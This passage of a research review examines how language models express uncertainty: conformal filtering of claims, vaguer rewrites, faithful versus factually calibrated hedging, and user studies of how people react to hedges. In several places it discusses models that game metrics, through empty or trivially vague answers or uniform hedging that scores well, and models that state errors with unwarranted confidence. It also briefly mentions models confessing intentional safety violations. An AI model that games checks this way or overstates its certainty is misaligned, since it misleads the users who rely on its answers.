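| Questions from Google searches | about 75% | about 90% | about a quarter |
| Mathematics | about 75% | about 90% | about a tenth |

The researchers checked only 50 answers for each task and counted subjective claims as correct. They repeatedly split the answers in half, using one half to set the cut-off and the other to test it. Across these splits, the share of correct answers had a standard deviation of about nine percentage points.

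Deleting claims can also mislead readers when every remaining claim is true. When asked about John Estes, GPT-4 listed four people with that name and asked for more information. The filtered text describes only the blues musician Sleepy John Estes, so a reader looking for one of the others would not learn that they exist.

A stricter target can remove every claim from an answer, and the empty answer then counts as a success because it contains no false claims. *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (2026) measures how often this happens in systems that consult documents before answering. With a target of 95%, only 17% to 60% of questions kept a non-empty answer, and 11% to 43% of claims were kept. In the worst case, 83% of answers were empty, so 83% would have counted as fully supported even if every other answer had been false.

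*Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports two cases in which only 78% and 72% of the non-empty answers were fully supported. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) therefore proposes reporting how many answers are non-empty and whether they are enough to answer the question. It also finds that conformal filters become unreliable when new data differ from the calibration data.

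### Rewriting a claim instead of deleting it

The method in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* tries to keep part of a doubtful claim. The model writes a series of vaguer versions, gives its confidence in each, and keeps the most specific one whose confidence is above a cut-off. It deletes the claim only if no version passes. For example, in a 2023 Google demonstration, the chatbot Bard wrongly credited the James Webb Space Telescope (JWST) with the first pictures of a planet outside our solar system. The less specific claim "JWST has taken pictures of exoplanets" would have been true and still informative.

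To compare rewriting with deletion, the researchers measure how far a claim narrows down the possibilities:

I = 1 − log(number of things the claim fits) / log(number of things of that type)

Wikidata, a public database, lists about 12.4 million people, 20,313 of them born in London. "Born in London" therefore scores 0.39, while "born in England" scores 0.28 and "is a person" scores zero.

For all five models tested, rewriting left fewer errors than deletion when both retained the same amount of information. On biographies, rewriting reduced the area under the curve of errors against retained information by 36% for GPT-5.2 and by an average of 21% across the five models, compared with deletion. The average reduction on LongFact was 13%. Telling a model to match its level of detail to its certainty as it wrote worked less well than rewriting, with error rates 12 percentage points higher on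 biographies and 10 points higher on LongFact at the same amount of information.

### Conformal Linguistic Calibration

In *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025) connect vague answers to hedges by reading a hedged claim as a set of possible answers. If a model is asked which US city is largest and answers "Possibly Los Angeles", it leaves other cities open without naming them. It could instead make a plain claim that covers the whole set, such as "a coastal city". On this view, "I don't know" is the vaguest possible claim, because it excludes nothing.

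The system first asks Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, the same question 100 times. GPT-4o groups answers with the same meaning and builds a series of growing sets, starting with one that contains only the most common answer. Each larger set adds the answers most similar to those already included, even if others are more common. For the date of Brexit, a set containing 2020 would gain 2019 before 2016, because neighbouring years are easier to describe together.

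GPT-4o then writes a claim that fits the answers in the set and excludes the others. The prompt presents these answers as the beliefs of a person who may be mistaken, because GPT-4o otherwise tends to ignore answers it can identify as false. One researcher checked about 50 of these claims. Of the sampled answers that fit a claim, 81% belonged to its set, and 91% of the answers that a claim was meant to cover did fit it.

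The remaining choice is how many of the 100 samples a set must cover. Covering 90 samples doesn't make a claim 90% likely to be true, because the model may repeat the same mistake. Jiang and colleagues therefore test each possible number on questions with known answers, using a method called Learn-Then-Test. For each number, they first assume that the error rate is above the permitted level. They accept the number only if these questions produce too few errors for that to be plausible.

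With a chosen probability, the method guarantees that the error rate on new questions stays below the permitted level. Unlike the simpler conformal rule, it doesn't require every larger set to produce a safer claim. This matters because GPT-4o's claim for a large set may exclude an answer that its claim for a smaller set allows. The new questions must still resemble the calibration questions, and the guarantee applies on average across questions, not to each claim.

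In tests on SimpleQA and Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, the error rates stayed within the guarantee. On SimpleQA, the small model's vaguer answers were also right more often than GPT-4o's ordinary ones, which were right 38% of the time. Asked where the singer Pepi Litman was born, the model originally answered Kyiv, which was wrong. The vaguer answer "a major cultural and historical center in central or eastern Ukraine" was also wrong, and the system had to drop "central or eastern" to make it true.

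Vaguer answers also beat refusal by a wide margin on SimpleQA. The comparison matches a model that refuses, say, 40% of questions with one whose claims cover 40% of the sampled answers on average. The two models may not give a reader the same amount of information, so the result shows that vague answers are more often true but doesn't show whether they are more useful.

Jiang and colleagues also finetuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 3,770 of the rewritten claims, so that it could make a claim vaguer without drawing 100 samples. A user chooses one of four confidence levels, from "guess" to "certain". For claims from biographies, the share of true claims generally rose with the chosen level, while the model before finetuning didn't follow the levels consistently.

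### Vague answers that are true but useless

One objection to using less specific answers is that any claim becomes true if it is vague enough. Under the grading instructions for Conformal Linguistic Calibration, "something" is correct when the right answer is "lion", and "somebody wrote it" is correct when the question is who wrote *The Great Gatsby*. A system that always answered "something" would get a nearly perfect score.

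Jiang and colleagues reply that their error rates stayed close to the permitted level, whereas trivial claims would have almost no errors. So the answers weren't all trivial, but a mixture of trivial claims and specific false ones could produce the same error rate. They also measured how surprising each claim was given the question, and found that informativeness fell steadily as the sets grew.

Several outputs of the trained rewriter are close to empty:

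| Original claim | Rewritten at the "confident" level |
|---|---|
| Kadegaon is in the Kolhapur district | It is in a district of Maharashtra, India |
| Carl Rackemann played 10 One-Day Internationals | The number he played is a positive integer |
| Tim Whitnall was born on May 12, 1954 | There is no available information about his birthdate |

The first answer still helps someone find the village on a map, but the second gives a cricket fan no useful information. The third is worse than a refusal because it presents the model's uncertainty as a claim that nobody has the information.

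Researchers have several ways to penalise overly general answers. GRANOLA-EQ is meant to exclude answers that anyone could guess from the question alone, such as "Earth" for a birthplace, though about 6% of the answers in a manual check were still trivial. Ellinger and Groh compared their models with generic replies such as "an author". Under their ranking rule, the generic replies won more often than they lost against every model, both before and after training. The rule ranks any true answer above a false one, so the results don't show whether readers would want the generic replies.

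Even an informative range can be useless for some purposes. Suppose a model is unsure whether a dose is 5 mg or 50 mg. "Between 5 and 50 mg" is true, but a patient who relied on it could take ten times too much. Refusing and directing the patient to the label or a pharmacist is safer. Names are a different problem because they don't lie on a scale. A theatre staging *The Adding Machine* can't credit the play to "an American playwright". If the model is torn between two names, giving both provides more information than describing what the two people have in common.

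### A range compared with a probability

A range shows how far off an answer might be, which a probability alone does not. If a model dates a museum to "1987, about 60%", the other 40% could be spread over the 1980s or over two centuries. Someone sorting museums by decade needs to know which, and "the late 1980s" makes the decade clear. Ellinger and Groh make the same point about Einstein's birthday, since "probably March 10, 1879" doesn't show whether the day, the month or the year is in doubt.

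The answer "the late 1980s" leaves out that 1987 is the most likely year. The quiz-writer would gain 0.2 on average by using "1987, about 60%", but gains nothing from the range unless the question can ask for the decade. The range also gives the plaque-buyer more years to search in the archive.

Readers also can't tell how likely an unhedged range is to be wrong. If answers like "the late 1980s" are right 90% of the time, one in ten is wrong but stated with confidence. The developer has accepted that error rate for every reader, as with a refusal threshold. A user of the trained rewriter can choose a stricter level, but must do so before seeing the answer.

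The model can avoid much of this by giving both a range and a year, as in "very likely the late 1980s, and probably 1987". The sorter can use the range, the quiz-writer can use the year, and the plaque-buyer knows where to start looking and that the date still needs checking.

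## Should stated doubt match the facts or the model's own state?

The "probably" in a reply such as "probably 1987" can be accurate in two ways. Factual calibration, the standard in the earlier sections, requires that most of the answers a model calls probable be true. Faithful uncertainty requires that the model usually give the same answer when asked again, whether or not that answer is true. A model that keeps repeating one mistake can therefore be faithful and still mislead the reader.

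### How researchers measure faithfulness

Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, split a response into assertions and give each one two numbers between 0 and 1. Decisiveness, dec(A), is the probability that a reader would give to assertion A, judging only by the wording. Intrinsic confidence, conf(A), is the share of further answers to the same question that don't contradict A. They draw 20 such answers. The faithfulness of a response with N assertions is

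1 − (1/N) Σ |dec(A) − conf(A)|

In the museum example, six of the ten samples gave 1987, so the intrinsic confidence is 0.6. A plain "1987" has a decisiveness of 1 and scores 0.6, while "1987, about 60%" scores 1.0. An answer of "1987, about 20%" also scores 0.6, because too much doubt lowers the score just as too little does.

Only contradictions between the model's answers lower this measure of confidence. If a model says half the time that Barack Obama was born in "Hawaii" and half the time in "Honolulu, Hawaii", the measure still gives it full confidence. Semantic entropy would register uncertainty here, because it groups two answers only if each implies the other.

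A simple average over answers favours confident models, since if a model never hedges, its score equals its average confidence. Yona and colleagues therefore sort the answers into ten groups by intrinsic confidence and give each group equal weight. They call the result conditional mean faithful generation (cMFG). A model that sounds certain of everything scores 0.5, which they use as the baseline.

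That baseline is too low. Suppose a model states every answer with the same decisiveness d, and its intrinsic confidences cover the range from 0 to 1 evenly. Its cMFG is then

1 − ∫₀¹ |d − v| dv = 1/2 + d − d²

A model that states the same confidence, d, in every answer gets a faithfulness score of 0.5 when d is 1, 0.71 when d is 0.7 and 0.75 when d is 0.5. It could score 0.75 by adding "chances are about even" to every answer, without detecting anything about its own state. A score between 0.5 and 0.75 is therefore weak evidence of faithful hedging.

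### A false answer that the model always repeats

Suppose the museum opened in 1989, but a model gives 1987 in all 20 samples because it learned the wrong date in training. The table shows the faithfulness and Brier penalty of three replies.

| Reply | Faithfulness (higher is better) | Brier penalty (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| "1987" | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| "1987, about 60%" | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| "1987, about 10%" | 0.1 | 0.01 |

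The most faithful reply is the worst one for a reader who wants to know when the museum opened.

Yona and colleagues defend this result with the similar case of a model that has absorbed a falsehood from conspiracy channels. If the model hedged the falsehood heavily, they argue, it would misrepresent its own state. They also argue that factual calibration demands too much, because it requires a model to distinguish its true claims from its false ones. A model that couldn't do this would have to hedge every answer equally, which would make its hedges useless.

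The argument about equal hedging applies only to a model whose confidence separates right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. Most models do better than that, and a developer can correct their confidence without changing the order of the answers. Hager and colleagues did this with isotonic regression, which lowered the museum answer's 60% to 45%. The corrected figure is less faithful to the model's own state, but the quiz-writer needs it, because a quiz-writer who was told 60% would use the answer and lose 0.1 on average (0.45 − 0.55).

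The two standards agree when the model's intrinsic confidence is calibrated, so that, for example, answers it gives 60% of the time are right in 60% of cases. Faithful wording conveys the model's confidence to the reader but can't make that confidence more accurate.

### The argument for faithful hedging

Yona and colleagues (2026) use faithfulness to argue for hedging over refusal. They claim that models can't separate their errors from their right answers well enough, but can detect their own uncertainty. They count a suitably hedged error as a hypothesis rather than a hallucination, and conclude that hedging keeps useful content that refusal discards.

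Yona and colleagues argue that models can't separate their errors from their correct answers well enough for refusal to work well. Besides published AUROCs, they cite a proof that no computable model can verify every truth. The proof shows that some errors will remain, but refusal could work well without perfect verification. They also cite a more relevant result from training. In 2025, Joglekar and colleagues trained models to confess to intentional safety violations, and this ability didn't carry over to hallucinations. Yona and colleagues infer that a model can't report an error that it doesn't represent internally.

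Yona and colleagues doubt that models have a single representation of truth that covers every obscure fact. This is their answer to the objection that models do encode the truth and researchers need better probes to find it. The evidence in the first section supports them on obscure facts, but their claim is weaker for popular trivia.

To hedge faithfully, a model must match its stated doubt to how often it would give the same answer, whether or not that answer is right. This frequency depends on the model's weights and not on outside facts, so Yona and colleagues consider the problem solvable in principle. However, the model may not have this frequency available when it writes "probably". Researchers estimate it by drawing 20 more answers, and only experiments can show whether a model can do so in one attempt.

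Agreement among samples may also not measure belief, because it depends on the sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random the answers are. Suppose the model chooses among the three years in a single step, and at a temperature of 1 the probabilities are 60% for 1987 and 30% and 10% for the other two. The probability of 1987 rises to 78% at a temperature of 0.5 and falls to 47% at 2. The faithful confidence changes with the temperature, even though the model's knowledge of the museum stays the same.

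Yona and colleagues cite evidence that finetuning a pretrained model into an assistant makes it concentrate on its most likely answers and become overconfident. The assistant could then accurately report how much its own answers agree with each other and still sound too sure. They call for finetuning methods that preserve the pretrained model's uncertainty.

They also give the hedge a modest meaning. "I am confident" means that the model would probably give the same answer again, which avoids any claim about belief. But their measure defines decisiveness as the probability a reader would assign to the assertion being true. The measure therefore compares a reader's estimate of truth with how often the model repeats its answer, and these can differ widely.

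The new definition treats a hedged error as a hypothesis rather than a hallucination, but the falsehood remains in the text. The definition also needs a cut-off, because a false claim given 85% confidence is neither fully confident nor clearly tentative. Without further conditions, a model could reduce its hallucinations to zero by hedging everything. Yona and colleagues reply that uniform hedging carries no information and that hedges must therefore be faithful. Their reply is sound, but cMFG is a poor test of faithfulness, since uniform hedging can score 0.75 on it. Researchers who adopt the definition should still report how many errors a model makes with and without hedges.

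Yona and colleagues consider a group of answers that a model gives with 60% confidence. Hedging lets the reader see these answers, whereas refusing withholds them all, including correct ones like those the threshold discarded in the first section's simulation.

But they say that 60% of the answers in their example are right only "if the confidence is well-calibrated", so how useful faithful hedges are depends on factual calibration. If only 20% of the answers were right, the hedge would be just as faithful, but the reader would be better off without most of the answers.

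The argument covers short questions with clear answers. Yona and colleagues set aside long-form generation, ambiguous questions and contested claims, although they suggest that a model could flag a single date or line of code in a longer text. The measure would need to change for longer texts because it averages over assertions. If a model's wording matches its confidence in nine claims, but it states a tenth with full certainty when its intrinsic confidence is only 0.2, the response still scores 0.92, even if the tenth claim is the one that matters most to the reader.

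### Errors that no hedge marks

Under the faithfulness standard, a model should state a wrong answer without doubt if it would give that answer every time. Yona and colleagues accept that such an error is still a hallucination, "albeit a faithful one", and call it an honest mistake.

They cite Simhi and colleagues (2025), among others, as evidence that these confident errors exist. It is less clear how common they are. In Meyer and colleagues' trivia study, DeepSeek Flash repeated four of its nine errors in all three further samples. But a model that gives an answer 75% of the time has a 42% chance of repeating it in three further samples, so DeepSeek Flash may have been less certain of some of those four answers than the repetition suggests.

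*Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, another 2025 paper by Simhi and colleagues, makes the stronger claim that models can hallucinate with certainty despite having the knowledge to answer correctly. If so, correcting an honest mistake doesn't always require adding knowledge to the model. A different prompt or better training might bring out the right answer it already has.

Factual calibration can also help a little. Suppose a developer finds that when a model gives the same answer about an obscure date every time it is asked, that answer is right only 80% of the time. The developer can train the model to attach "about 80%" to all such answers. Someone who needs to be 90% sure of a date before buying a plaque would then know to check the archive, even though the label doesn't show which dates are wrong. A faithful model would give no warning, because its stated confidence would match the consistency of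 its answers.

### Asking a model to hedge

Yona and colleagues first tested five models, from Gemini Nano to GPT-4, on about 930 questions each from PopQA and Natural Questions. With an ordinary prompt, none hedged, and cMFG scores ranged from 0.52 to 0.57. An instruction to hedge when uncertain raised Gemini Ultra's score to 0.70 on PopQA, but the other scores stayed below 0.60. Adding worked examples raised GPT-4's score to 0.63 on PopQA and lowered Gemini Ultra's to 0.53. Even in the best cases, decisiveness was only weakly correlated with intrinsic confidence.

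*MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to 16 models and ten sets of questions. Without an instruction to hedge, the models averaged between 0.36 and 0.54. When the researchers chose the best of several simple prompts for each model and test, the averages rose to between 0.50 and 0.62.

When another AI model judged the decisiveness of 300 hedged answers using the 2024 set-up, its scores had a correlation of only 0.21 with people's ratings of the same phrases. A new judge and prompt raised this to 0.67, which still leaves considerable error in the results.

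The paper's own method, MetaFaith, needs no training. GPT-4o or Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes a system instruction, which a model receives before the user's question. The most effective version describes the model as highly aware of its own uncertainty and gives examples of hedges. It raised average cMFG by up to 0.24 over a simple request to hedge. Human annotators preferred its answers to those from the simple request 83% of the time.

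To find out which part of the instruction mattered, Liu and colleagues removed the description of self-awareness and kept the guidance on hedging. The ranges below cover instructions by the two writing models, tested on PopQA:

| Model | Simple request | Guidance on hedging only | With the description of self-awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.60 | 0.66–0.67 | 0.72–0.73 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.57 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.75 |
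| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.63–0.64 |
| Llama3.1-70B | 0.53 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.72–0.74 |

Hedging guidance alone produced between about half and just over three-quarters of the improvement. Liu and colleagues conclude that the description of self-awareness is crucial, and it did help all four models. But no score in the table is above 0.75, which a model could reach by hedging every answer at 50%. The scores don't show whether the models did this.

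The way they measured intrinsic confidence adds further doubt. They used a beam search, which keeps the most likely texts instead of drawing answers at random, so the share of those texts that agree may differ from how often a model would repeat an answer. They also tried other measures of uncertainty but dropped them because those measures matched the models' decisiveness poorly.

### Training a model to report its own state

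*Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express Their Uncertainty* (Eikema et al., 2025) presents Faithful Uncertainty Tuning (FUT), a supervised finetuning method whose training answers express doubt through simple sentence templates. FUT estimates the model's confidence from agreement among its samples. As with other finetuning on fixed labels, the labels can go out of date as the model changes.

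Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, re-measure the model's confidence during training. The model answers each question 32 times and gives a numerical confidence for every sentence. The reward is higher when these numbers match how consistent the 32 answers are, and it also includes terms for accuracy, factual calibration and format.

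The metacognitive feedback comes from a further question. The model predicts what share of its stated confidences are faithful, meaning within 0.10 of the measured values. If f is the true share and g is the prediction, the training calculates

Z = 1 − (g − f)²

The training method RLMF rewards faithful responses most when the model also judges its own faithfulness correctly. For responses with above-average faithfulness, it multiplies the part of the learning signal that comes from faithfulness by 1 + Z, where Z is higher when the model predicts its own faithfulness more accurately. If half the confidences are faithful, the factor is 2 when the model predicts half and 1.75 when it predicts all. Another model can then turn the numerical confidences into hedges.

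The next table averages results over ten tests. The faithfulness score is cMFG*, a revised version of cMFG. "Plain RL" uses the same rewards without the multiplier. The Brier score compares intrinsic confidence with accuracy, and lower is better. Liu and colleagues ran all the methods themselves, including FUT.

| Model and method | Faithfulness (cMFG*) | Right answers | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
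| Llama3.1-8B, prompted to hedge | 0.60 | 31% | 0.33 |
| MetaFaith | 0.67 | 28% | 0.36 |
| FUT | 0.66 | 31% | 0.29 |
| Plain RL | 0.77 | 40% | 0.20 |
| RLMF | 0.84 | 41% | 0.26 |
| Qwen3-8B, prompted to hedge | 0.54 | 55% | 0.31 |
| MetaFaith | 0.63 | 51% | 0.29 |
| FUT | 0.67 | 38% | 0.41 |
| Plain RL | 0.51 | 59% | 0.26 |
| RLMF | 0.83 | 57% | 0.19 |

RLMF had the highest faithfulness for both models and didn't reduce accuracy. On PopQA, its stated confidence followed intrinsic confidence across the whole range, whereas FUT and the original models followed it poorly when it was low. This match across the range is much better evidence of faithful hedging than a cMFG of 0.75. GPT-5 scored 0.61 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.70 with a MetaFaith prompt and little or no reasoning, so greater general ability doesn't seem to be enough for faithful hedging.

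The benefit of the metacognitive multiplier is harder to judge. Liu and colleagues report that RLMF beats plain RL by up to 63%, but that figure comes from Qwen, whose plain RL version scored below the untrained model, and the gain for Llama was 9%. The choice of training questions also mattered. RLMF normally trains on the 1,000 PopQA questions where the model rated its own hedging as most faithful and the 1,000 where it rated it as least faithful. With randomly chosen questions, Qwen's accuracy was 23% instead of 57%.

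### Sensing doubt or imitating it

A model could learn when doubt usually appears in its training examples without using information about its own state. Yona and colleagues give the example of a model that hedges whenever a question names something rare. Such shortcuts can be effective, since versions of BlenderBot's calibrator that used only the question did about as well as those that also used the chatbot's activations.

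The distinction matters most when a subject's fame is a poor guide to the model's accuracy. A model may correctly answer many questions about one obscure museum because its training data included the museum's website. If it hedges every question about small museums, it will express doubt about answers it would get right. It may also confidently repeat a mistake about a famous museum.

Yona and colleagues list several possible tests of self-knowledge. A researcher can insert a concept into a model's activations and check whether the model reports it. Another test compares models' predictions about themselves with predictions about other models. If a second model can predict the first model's uncertainty just as well from the question alone, the first model's stated doubt is probably not evidence of self-knowledge.

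The RLMF results are partial evidence against simple shortcuts. Models trained on mathematical word problems still averaged 0.80 to 0.81 over the ten tests, which a rule about rare names couldn't explain, though a general sense of which questions are difficult might. An earlier round of supervised finetuning had also used data from 200 examples of each test task, so the other tests weren't completely new.

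Liu and colleagues also found that models became better at predicting their own faithfulness as training continued. This could be a sign of self-knowledge, but a simpler explanation is that a model that always predicts a high share of faithful stated confidences becomes more accurate as that share rises. Liu and colleagues caution that better self-assessment on one task isn't the same as broad metacognitive awareness.

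### Did faithful hedges also match the facts?

The published Brier scores are only indirect evidence on this question, because they measure the model's intrinsic confidence, not the confidence it states. Even for intrinsic confidence, the results are mixed. MetaFaith made the Brier score worse for Llama and better for Qwen, while FUT did the opposite. RLMF improved it for both, but its reward includes factual calibration, so the improvement can't all be credited to faithfulness. For Llama, plain RL was less faithful than RLMF but had a better Brier score.

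The earlier comparison of 16 models also suggests that the two goals can conflict. Liu and colleagues found that higher faithfulness went with a worse Brier score for every model, though often only weakly. The link comes from comparing different tests and prompts, so it doesn't show that making a model more faithful harms its factual calibration.

They also tried three methods meant to improve factual calibration. With temperature scaling, which adjusts all confidence scores by a single number, cMFG stayed within 0.47–0.69 and rose in half of the 16 comparisons. With the other two methods, it fell from 0.51–0.62 to 0.10–0.29. Part of this drop is probably due to the metric. If every level of confidence had equal weight, even the worst possible hedging would score about 0.25, so scores as low as 0.10 suggest that the confidences were bunched in a narrow range. Liu and colleagues later revised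 the metric because it was sensitive to how the confidences were distributed.

After RLMF, Llama answered 41% of the questions correctly. Stating 41% confidence in every answer would give a Brier score of 0.41 × 0.59, or 0.24, slightly better than the 0.26 for its intrinsic confidence. Perfectly faithful hedges would therefore predict Llama's errors slightly worse than that fixed number, though far better than sounding certain every time, which would score 0.59. Qwen's intrinsic confidence scored 0.19, compared with 0.25 for a fixed 57%, so its faithful hedges would also help readers somewhat in deciding which answers to trust.

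## Do readers use stated confidence as intended?

A hedge reduces the harm of an error only if it changes what the reader does. With the stakes used earlier, refusal becomes the better reply once about 3% of people buying a plaque overlook the stated confidence of "about 60%". Experiments with people give some idea of how often readers overlook or misread hedges.

### What "I'm not sure, but" does to reliance

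Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, had 404 people in the United States answer eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. One of four groups had no AI. The other three saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which the researchers had taken from Microsoft's Copilot. Four of these answers were right and four were wrong. One group saw the answers without hedges. In another, half of the answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me", and in the last, half began with an impersonal one such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedge did not indicate whether an answer was wrong.

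First-person hedges lowered agreement with the AI from 80.9% to 74.8% and raised the share of correct final answers from 63.9% to 72.8%. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects (77.6% and 67.9%) that were not statistically significant. People without the AI had the highest share of correct answers, 74.2%, which is unsurprising because the AI was wrong half the time.

An exploratory analysis separates the questions that the AI got right from those it got wrong. The figures are estimates from a statistical model:

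| What people saw | Final answer correct when the AI was right | Final answer correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| AI that never hedged | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| First-person group, answers without a hedge | 92.2% | 43.6% |
| First-person group, hedged answers | 89.2% | 52.0% |
| Impersonal group, answers without a hedge | 94.8% | 32.8% |
| Impersonal group, hedged answers | 83.1% | 48.0% |

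When the AI hedged a wrong answer in the first person, 48% of people still gave that answer, compared with 35% of people who didn't have the AI. So not everyone who gave the wrong answer was relying on the AI, but the error still did harm despite the hedge.

The first-person group also did better than the no-hedge group on wrong answers that carried no hedge (43.6% against 33.0%). Seeing doubt on some answers may have made people more careful with the rest. They also reported searching the internet themselves more often on hedged answers (34.1%) than on the others (23.0%), which is how readers are supposed to respond to a hedge.

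### Would no answer have been better?

The experiment has no refusals, but the group without AI is a rough substitute, since those people also had to find the answer themselves. Let q be the share of the AI's answers that are right. A first-person hedged answer raises accuracy by 11.3 percentage points when the AI is right (89.2 − 77.9) and lowers it by 12.7 when the AI is wrong (64.7 − 52.0). It is therefore better than no answer when

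11.3q > 12.7(1 − q)

which means when q is above about 53%. The same calculation gives 75% for the AI that never hedged and 76% for impersonal hedges. So a first-person hedge made moderately reliable answers worth giving, while an impersonal one hardly changed the break-even point.

These thresholds are rough. Random guessing gets about half of yes-or-no questions right, so 53% is a very low bar, and the threshold might be quite different for questions about dates or names. People who receive a refusal may also behave differently from people who never knew about an AI.

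Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, tested refusals but did not compare them with hedged answers. A direct test would respond to each reader's questions with either a hedged answer or a refusal, chosen at random for each question, and measure the reader's decisions.

### Hedges that readers treat as refusals

Some phrases cause readers to disregard an answer almost completely. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, measured how often people relied on trivia answers introduced by different phrases:

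| Phrase before the answer | Relied on |
|---|---|
| "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's" | 0% |
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "While there is some uncertainty, I would guess" | 16% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm pretty confident it's" | 84% |
| "I'm sure it's" | 88% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

All the published percentages are multiples of four, which suggests about 25 judgments per phrase. If so, the gap between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" could easily be due to chance, but the gap between the weak and strong phrases is too large for that.

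"I'm not sure" was also by far the most common expression of doubt that Zhou and colleagues collected from chat models. Suppose a model gives the museum's opening year with this phrase and is right 60% of the time. If only 4% of quiz-writers use the answer, it loses nearly all of its benefit over a refusal, because readers discount the correct answers as heavily as the errors they were meant to discount.

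Kim and colleagues found much milder effects, with 73.4% agreement on answers hedged in the first person. That figure includes everyone who reached the same conclusion as the AI, even people who looked up the answer. The AI's answers also came with a paragraph of explanation and links, and the hedges ended in "it seems to me" or "I would guess" rather than "maybe".

### When the doubt is in the right place

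Readers respond better when hedges are informative. In a joint task for people and an AI system, *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) placed hedges on exactly the turns where the AI was wrong. People's acceptance of those turns fell from 59% to 34%. Acceptance of the correct, unhedged turns went from 79% to 74%, but the difference was not significant.

In another condition, the system placed hedges according to its own uncertainty, flagging 29 wrong turns and 13 correct ones. Acceptance fell by 15.8 percentage points for the flagged errors and by 18.4 points for correct turns. Neither change was statistically significant, so the study can't establish that self-placed hedges did more harm than good. It does show how much of the benefit depends on telling wrong turns from correct ones, since people saw the same kind of hedge in both conditions.

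*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers et al., 2024) compared people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's own confidence. People's confidence was less well calibrated than the model's and worse at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Both gaps narrowed for all three models tested when the wording of explanations matched the model's confidence. The researchers found this by selecting matching explanations from an experiment they had already run. Even with matched wording, people's calibration error generally remained higher than the model's.

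Showing uncertainty in more detail can have unwanted effects. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people eight medical questions and GPT-4o-mini's answers, half of which were wrong. One group saw no information about uncertainty, and the others saw it for the whole answer, for each step of the reasoning or for each word.

In one study, colouring uncertain words red made people agree with the AI more often. Confidence scores for each reasoning step didn't raise agreement, but people who saw them did less checking of their own. No display reliably improved accuracy. The study deliberately used typical confidence scores, which are often too high, so these results don't show what accurate highlighting would do. People may have agreed more with the red highlighting because they took the uncoloured words as verified. If so, a long answer that flags a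 few claims could make readers trust the others too much.

Higher stated confidence doesn't always bring people closer to a model's view. In lie detection, *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) found that people's judgments moved further from the AI's as its confidence rose, especially when it called a statement deceptive. Part of this pattern would appear even if people ignored the AI and always gave a middling judgment, because a more confident prediction is further from the middle.

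### Why phrases are a noisy code

Training methods usually match phrases to probabilities using a table of average meanings. In the tables described earlier, "likely" means 75% or slightly more, and "possible" means 30%. A 2019 survey behind several of these methods covers just 18 phrases, and the averages don't show how much respondents disagreed.

Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, give the example of "I believe the answer is apple", which one person could reasonably read as 30% and another as 70%. Suppose half of all readers take "I believe it opened in 1987" to mean 30% and half take it to mean 70%, when the true chance is 60%. Only the quiz-writers who read it as 70% will use the year, so the average gain falls from 0.2 to 0.1. The plaque-buyers who read it as 30% will skip an archive visit that would have been worth making.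 Readers lose half of the hedge's value even though their average interpretation, 50%, is fairly close to the true chance.

To measure a wider range of phrases, Tao and colleagues had four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, write answers at five levels of confidence. The prompt included the correct answer and an instruction to vary the wording, so the sentences ranged from "He was precisely 20 years of age" to "Maybe Ken Noda was 20 years old". Five online workers then rated each of 10,000 sentences from 0 to 100.

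Some workers gave a rating of 100 to sentences that declined to answer, although the instructions called for 0. To filter the ratings, Tao and colleagues identified workers who handled these sentences correctly, calculated the average and standard deviation of their ratings at each level, and discarded every rating more than one standard deviation from the average. Of 50,000 ratings, 12,762 remained, and only 1,622 sentences still had the required three ratings.

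If all the ratings had followed a normal distribution with the same average and spread as the careful workers' ratings, about 68% would have passed the filter, but only 26% did. Carelessness probably explains much of the difference. But the filter also removes honest disagreement, so the final dataset makes phrases look more precise than they are.

The dataset is still useful for checking automatic judges of wording. A small model trained on human ratings had a typical error of about 7 points, compared with about 17 for GPT-5 using Yona and colleagues' 2024 prompt for measuring decisiveness.

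### Numbers compared with words

A percentage removes the need to interpret "probably", but models' percentages aren't always better than their phrases. Tao and colleagues compared the two on SimpleQA. They told models to hedge when uncertain and converted the hedges to numbers with their small model, then separately asked for percentages. Their AUROC scores count a refusal as zero confidence, while their ECE scores exclude refusals.

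| Model | AUROC: words | AUROC: numbers | ECE: words | ECE: numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.82 | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.49 |
| GPT-5 | 0.53 | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.68 |

Words were much better for Claude Sonnet 4 and numbers for GPT-5. Without the instruction to hedge, words scored worse for every model in the table. The scores are also based on each phrase's average meaning, so they leave out the disagreement between real readers.

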